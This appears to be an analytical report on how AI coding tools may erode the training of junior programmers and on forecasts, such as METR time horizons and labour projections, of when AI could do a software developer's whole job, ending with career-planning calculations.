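In Ide's model, each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Every project needs more than one novice, so only the better experts get any. In Ide's numerical example, a project needs 1.7 novices, and there are enough novices for the best 59 per cent of experts. If AI does the work of half a novice on each project, the best experts need only 1.2 novices each. The novices they no longer need move to weaker experts and so end up less skilled, and 83 per cent of experts now have someone to train.

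In this illustrative example, no beginner loses a job, and output jumps by 68 per cent at first. But the next generation learns from weaker teachers on average, so output then grows by about 10 per cent a period instead of 30. The initial gain is gone after three periods of about ten years each. Automation could therefore damage training without the damage showing up in counts of entry-level jobs.

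The best experts have no reason to prevent the automation of beginners' tasks. A beginner might gladly pay to train with one of them, but the most they can offer is to work for free. The expert therefore compares the machine with the beginner's labour and ignores what the beginner would have produced later.

In Ide's model, beginners still get trained if the technology creates new tasks that need people, or if it saves so much supervision time that the best experts take on more projects and need more beginners in total. The second is unlikely if AI is only slightly better than a beginner, or if supervising people is what limits the expert. Automating chores that teach beginners nothing does not harm their training.

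Ide thinks the evidence on generative AI so far looks more like displacement, but acknowledges that it doesn't track where the displaced juniors go. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026), in *AI tooling replaces entry-level coders*, report that smaller businesses are making up for some of the lost hiring. That could help or hurt beginners' training, since a small business may offer more varied work but have no senior developer to review it.

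### What people learn while AI helps them

In these models, beginners learn by doing the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether they still learn when AI does part of it. They recruited 52 people who programmed in Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the full solution, and half worked without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

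According to Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, the group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 per cent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had made and fixed more errors themselves. Everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time, so a manager who looked only at completed work would have preferred the AI group, even though it learned less.

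Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
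| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI. The groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own methods, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. The participants earned a flat fee and were told to work fast, so they had little reason to care about Trio. An employee who must maintain the code next month has more reason to understand it. On the other hand, Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because people spend less time working out what to ask.

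Studies of students mostly suggest that AI helps them complete tasks more than it helps them learn. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI scored 89 per cent on a coding assessment and 26 without it scored 69 per cent, but the group without AI did better on a quiz about the material, both immediately and later. A meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues found significant learning gains only when students kept the AI during the test. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) cites a review of 58 studies of AI agents in programming education, about two-thirds of which reported superficial learning from relying on AI too much.

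### From junior to senior in South Korea

Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, looked for the same problem in workplaces and universities. In March 2026 they interviewed 14 people in South Korea for about 50 minutes each. Eight were students or recent graduates in computing or electrical engineering, and six were software engineers with at least six years' experience. Yu and Moon coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

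Most of the seniors said they now used AI for the simple work they had once given juniors. One start-up founder, who had let many juniors go in late 2025 and noticed no effect on productivity, asked, "What can a junior engineer do better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription?" (roughly $70 a month). But the founder had started out doing this kind of work as a part-time developer, and worried about who would become the next senior.

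The students described a similar loss at university. One chose to do assignments unaided until everyone else was getting nearly perfect scores with ChatGPT, and then felt forced to use it too. The same student got equal grades in two related courses but felt that one had taught machine learning and the other mostly how to use ChatGPT, so employers can learn less from such grades than they used to.

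One senior at a large company disagreed and said that juniors there did much the same work as before, with AI added. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect beginners at big firms, though one interview can't establish that.

The study helps show how training might break down, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. Yu and Moon recruited participants through their own contacts, and all the juniors were at the start of their careers, so nobody observed them failing to become seniors. South Korea is also unusual because workers there adopted AI very quickly and large technology companies have largely stopped recruiting graduates in annual cohorts.

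### Paying for practice that no longer pays for itself

One of the Korean teams designs tasks to train newcomers. The first might be to add a missing full stop to a live product and take the change through review and release. Later tasks are larger, and eventually the team asks newcomers to find a problem and try to solve it. Such a small first fix is worth almost nothing to the company, so the team is paying for training that a junior's work used to cover. Yu and Moon don't report whether newcomers trained this way progress faster.

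Experts can also lose skills when they use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study of doctors who began using AI in colonoscopies. In procedures they did without AI, the share in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4 per cent before they began using it to 22.4 per cent afterwards. Employers in some other occupations already pay for staff to practise. American nuclear regulators require operators to train regularly in simulators, and aviation regulators urge airlines to let pilots fly by hand. Programming has no regulator that could impose such rules on every employer, so a firm that adopts them voluntarily bears a cost that its competitors can avoid.

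Governments can share the cost of training. Singapore refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs when firms provide certified training, according to Garicano, who doesn't say how well this has worked. Firms could also ask trainees to accept lower pay for a period after training, but that moves the cost to the trainees. Some large employers, such as Infosys, are still recruiting beginners, but it will take years to find out how many become experts.

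Universities could do more of the training before people start work. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* proposes that they keep teaching the fundamentals, teach students when to trust AI and how to specify what they want, and stop relying on assignments that a model can complete. Studies so far have tested individual tools, not whole degrees. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 people to an ordinary chatbot, an AI teacher that wouldn't give complete solutions, or a similar teacher with a workbench for writing and running code. The workbench group improved most, among both weaker and stronger students, but each group was small. An earlier tutor that gave advice without revealing the solution raised exercise scores but not learning, according to *Knowledge Markers* (2026).

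### Can AI teach the beginners instead?

An AI tutor can answer a beginner's questions all day at little cost, which no senior developer can do. Ide's model omits this possibility, although the paper acknowledges that AI might spread tacit knowledge by showing novices many examples and guiding them on demand.

There is good evidence that people can learn well while using AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay with or without ordinary AI tools. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests without it, and the gain was still there a week later. Garicano told Epoch AI that customer service agents who worked with an AI assistant seemed to learn faster and keep what they had learned when it was switched off. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026)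 cites a trial in which students with a carefully designed AI tutor learned more in less time than a class with a human teacher, although the researchers tested them straight after the lessons.

The results are worse in programming, which none of these trials involved. One possible reason is that a model can give a programmer finished code that runs, so the programmer can complete the task without understanding it. Explanations are just as easy to get, but a junior programmer with a deadline has to choose to ask for them.

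Beginners may also not need all the old skills. Few programmers today can write machine code, as programmers did in the 1950s, because compilers now translate ordinary code into it, and beginners start with ordinary code. One of the Korean seniors expects children who grow up building things with AI to start work already at senior level. Experiments in which novices gained more from AI than experienced workers give this some support.

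The comparison with compilers works only if AI becomes about as reliable as they are. A compiler's output is almost always right, so programmers don't check it. They do have to check a model's code, and the people in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who relied most on AI were the least able to do so. If models become reliable enough for beginners to skip learning to check code, employers will also need fewer people to check it. Beginners would then need to be useful for something else, such as working out what a client wants, and they would have to learn that from people who already know how.

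## How soon could AI do the whole job?

A beginner who starts training today may need six or more years to become a senior developer, so the value of that training depends on how long employers will want senior developers. Leaders of AI companies have given very short estimates of how soon AI could do the work. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within a year. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. At Davos in January 2026, he said models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish.

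The best argument for dates like these is that AI improves fastest at programming, where a computer can check the answer, and AI research is largely programming. Better coding models therefore help researchers build the next models sooner. If each generation of models keeps speeding up the next, AI could learn the rest of the job, including working out what a client wants, before most firms have adjusted to today's agents.

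### How the leaders' forecasts have turned out

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, only one of which came true on time. The misses include Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code and OpenAI chief Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site selects the most publicised predictions, which are probably less accurate than average, and counts a prediction that comes true three months late as a miss.

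In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Todd (2026) finds company leaders only a little too optimistic and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

The forecast about code fails even with that allowance. Tripling Amodei's upper limit of six months moves the deadline to September 2026, but developers in the JetBrains survey, which ended in July, said agents had written about 47 per cent of their code on average. The forecast may fit AI companies better than ordinary firms. The Davos forecast runs out in January 2027 and will probably be wrong too, since agents still fall short on real work at both OpenAI and Epoch AI. Tripling its time limit would give Amodei until January 2029.

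The forecast about entry-level jobs runs to 2030. American unemployment was 4.1 per cent in October, far below 10 per cent, but employment of the youngest developers has fallen by nearly a fifth.

### Most forecasters expected too little

Most other people instead underestimated AI progress. Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

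| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
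| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts in the table were higher than most people's. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years.

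One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed predictions of benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 62 per cent and models scored 82.

Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on employment or GDP by now. AI's test scores and sales have grown faster than expected, but its effects on jobs haven't. Programmers can reasonably expect new models to beat most forecasts, but employers may not respond as quickly.

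### Extending METR's curve

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, allows a rough calculation. The calculation starts from the figures that Faisal gives for the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, a horizon of about 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months. If *H₀* is the horizon now and *d* the doubling time, the time until the horizon reaches *H* is

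t = d × log₂(H/H₀)

If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, starting from 40 hours, models would handle tasks that take a working month (167 hours) after 7.4 months, in the summer of 2027. They would handle tasks that take a working year (about 2,000 hours) after 20.3 months, in the summer of 2028. As recently as January 2026, one of the researchers behind the measure defended a long-run trend that put the working month in 2030.

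The answer changes a great deal with the starting values.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Time to a working month | Time to a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, METR's tasks | 3.6 months | 7 months | 20 months |
| 40 hours, METR's tasks | 6.4 months, METR's average since 2019 | 13 months | 36 months |
| 6 hours, at 80% success | 3.6 months | 17 months | 30 months |
| 2.4 hours, OpenAI's own work | 5 months | 31 months | 49 months |

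The six hours in the third row is the 80 per cent horizon that Todd expects by the end of 2026. The last row uses OpenAI's records of tasks that agents finished without help. Curves like METR's, fitted to the figures for each month, give a 50 per cent horizon of about 54 minutes in March and about 2 hours 20 minutes in October, which implies a doubling every five months. Two measurements are a weak basis for a trend, especially if researchers gave better agents harder work. But this row comes closest to a real workplace, and on its trend agents would reach tasks that take a working year in late 2030, more than two years later than in the first row.

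### Will the pace hold?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for using contrived tasks and a small, biased sample of human testers. If those problems made the starting horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, the size of systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, the dates would move by only about four months. An error that grew with task length would matter more, because it could make the doubling time wrong. This could happen if METR's best testers had tackled the hardest tasks, for example, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for it without more data from METR.

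The doubling time could also change. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about METR's January figures, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, up from an annual rate of threefold before 2024. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets and they could no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly. By November 2026 no slowdown had appeared.

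There is also evidence that progress could speed up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation inside Anthropic, which found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI's own contribution was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra says that if each improvement speeds up the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. The published report leaves out most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence is.

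Small differences in this assumption produce very different dates. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR cites a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Changing that parameter moves the model's forecast for when an automated programmer will arrive anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

Cotra's own forecasts are a reason not to be confident in either direction. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, then raised that to more than 100 hours in March after an unexpectedly strong result. The horizon was about 40 hours in November, so the first forecast was too low and the second looks too high.

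### From a long task to a job

Even if AI reached a time horizon of one working year on METR's tasks, that wouldn't mean it could do a programmer's job for a year, because the tasks don't include working with colleagues and clients or finding out what needs doing.

METR says that some work, especially where mistakes are costly and hard to spot, needs a success rate of 98 per cent or more before automation is worthwhile. An agent that makes 20 changes a week to a hospital's billing system would make four bad changes a week at 80 per cent success, and one every two and a half weeks at 98 per cent. METR would need about 300 varied tasks for each band of task length to measure a horizon at 99 per cent, but its January collection had 228 tasks in total. An employer therefore can't learn from METR's chart whether an agent is reliable enough to work unsupervised.

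METR also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work automated. A better agent may need help half as often, but its remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

However, AI may not need a one-year time horizon to do a year's work. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging task, but they can divide a month-long project fairly well and can almost always divide a year-long one. If agents could consistently complete 80-hour tasks, some could plan a project while others did the pieces, and all could keep far more thorough notes than people do. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But it might work for many projects, and then the working year in the table would be too high a threshold.

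### Reasons to expect a slower change

Some researchers expect the change to take much longer. In a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. If that means all work, including physical work, programming would presumably be automated earlier. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) defend the view that AI will spread through the economy as earlier technologies did. Those technologies took decades to spread because organisations had to change how they worked.

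Fast progress can be a reason to delay adopting AI, because adoption may cost less later. Suppose an insurer would have to spend $2 million preparing its 30-year-old claims system for agents, by writing tests and documenting rules, and would then save $500,000 a year. If better agents will halve the cost of preparation within a year, waiting a year cuts that cost by $1 million and loses $500,000 in savings. The insurer would do better to wait, and may face the same choice a year later. But a new insurer, with no old system to prepare, could use agents from the first day and take the older firm's customers.

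Companies that employ programmers also adopt AI faster than most. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose twentyfold in nine months. An estimate of decades may be reasonable for the whole economy, but it is probably too long for software firms.

Liability could delay firms for longer, because they have to pay for an agent's mistakes. Suppose replacing an engineer saves $150,000 a year but creates some chance of an outage that costs $10 million. The firm comes out ahead only if that chance is below 1.5 per cent a year. It can't easily tell 1 per cent from 2 without years of records, and a cautious manager will keep the engineer in the meantime. A company with a simple shopping app, where an outage costs $50,000, has much less reason to hesitate.

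Agents also lack context that staff know but haven't written down. Firms can record more of it, so this barrier will probably shrink if staff are willing to share the knowledge that makes them hard to replace.

### What the official projections assume

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2025 to 2035, published in August 2026, differ greatly from the AI companies' forecasts. The Bureau expects employment in computer and mathematical occupations to grow by 7.3 per cent, twice as fast as employment overall. The table compares the new figures with the Bureau's older projections. Some of the new figures come from Wagedex, a site that republishes the Bureau's data.

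| Occupation | Earlier projection | 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | +33.5% (2024–34) | +34.6% |
| Quality assurance analysts and testers | +11.8% (2023–33) | +5.7% |
| Web developers | +9.0% (2023–33) | +3.8% |
| Database administrators | +8.2% (2023–33) | −0.1% |
| Computer programmers | −9.6% (2023–33) | −7.3% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) projects that software developer jobs will grow by 15.8 per cent, or 267,700 jobs, in 2024–34, down from the 17.9 per cent projected for 2023–33. Developers are the largest occupation in the computer and mathematical group, so slower growth for the group probably means slower growth for them too. Data scientists are the exception, with jobs projected to rise from 275,600 to 371,000, according to dev.ua's *Top 3 IT professions that will see rapid growth in demand*. The Bureau expects firms to need them to build and use AI systems.

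The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes these projections in six linked steps. It estimates the size of the labour force, the growth of the whole economy, the demand for each kind of product, the output of each industry and the number of workers each industry needs, and then divides those workers among occupations. Its staff adjust the results for new technology "conservatively", for example when there is "convincing evidence for a long-term structural change". The Bureau would therefore account for a sudden change in what AI can do only after the evidence appeared. It advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of changes instead of the exact numbers. Read that way, the projections favour data scientists over programmers, and they are weaker for testers and web developers than they were two years earlier.

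Most projected hiring of software developers is to replace people who leave. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives 115,200 openings a year for developers between 2024 and 2034. Growth of about 267,600 jobs over the decade accounts for about 26,800 of those openings a year. The other 88,400, about three-quarters, exist because people retire or change occupation. If AI lets firms leave those posts empty, applicants could lose most of the openings even if firms dismiss no one.

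### What hiring at AI companies can tell us

If AI could already do an engineer's whole job, AI companies would have the most reason to stop hiring engineers, because they get the best models first and at the lowest cost. In a calculation, Cotra assumes that Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate. This is not a count of engineers, but it is useful to compare with Cotra's estimate of how much faster the researchers work.

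Cotra reasons that to double the overall pace of progress, Anthropic would have to find better algorithms and model designs about two to three times as fast, because computing power also contributes to progress and its growth hasn't sped up. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, though people tend to overestimate such gains.

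If a company keeps adding people when its researchers already work about ten times as fast, people evidently do something its models can't. This fits Gans and Goldfarb's argument that the remaining human tasks become more valuable as AI takes over the others. But it offers little reassurance to programmers elsewhere, because few employers grow like Anthropic, whose yearly revenue Todd puts at about $65 billion in September 2026. A town council that wants the same tax system next year as this year doesn't have that reason to keep hiring. A fall in the number of engineers at an AI company that was still growing fast would be a much clearer warning.

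### If the job lasts three, ten or twenty years

The date is uncertain, but a practitioner can work out which decisions depend on it. Suppose a data analyst who takes home $100,000 a year is considering a two-year master's degree. The degree would cost $260,000, including $60,000 in fees and $200,000 in lost pay, and would raise the analyst's take-home pay by $40,000 a year for as long as the occupation lasts.

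| The occupation lasts | Extra pay after the degree | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $40,000 | −$220,000 |
| 10 years | $320,000 | +$60,000 |
| 20 years | $720,000 | +$460,000 |

An evening course that costs $5,000 and adds $10,000 a year to income would pay for itself in six months, so it is worth taking in all three cases. The same reasoning favours training that an employer pays for over training that requires leaving work.

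If the job might last only three years, saving matters more than getting promoted. Someone who saves $3,000 a month would have $108,000 after three years, enough for 18 months of spending at $6,000 a month. A large mortgage that requires a developer's salary for 30 years is risky in all three scenarios, although most borrowers could pay down a good part of it in 20 years.

A developer's age determines which scenarios matter. A 58-year-old who plans to retire at 65 would lose the job before retiring if it lasted three years, but not if it lasted ten or twenty. Even if the job lasted twenty years, a 24-year-old would be only 44 when it ended, and so should expect to need a second occupation eventually.

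In the three-year case, a programmer who retrained for another desk job might gain very little time. METR found that time horizons for work that involves looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If those horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach today's software horizon in 19 to 24 months. Work that depends on physical presence or a legal licence would probably last longer, but it usually takes years to enter, and a programmer who left for it now would give up a good salary in the ten- and twenty-year cases.
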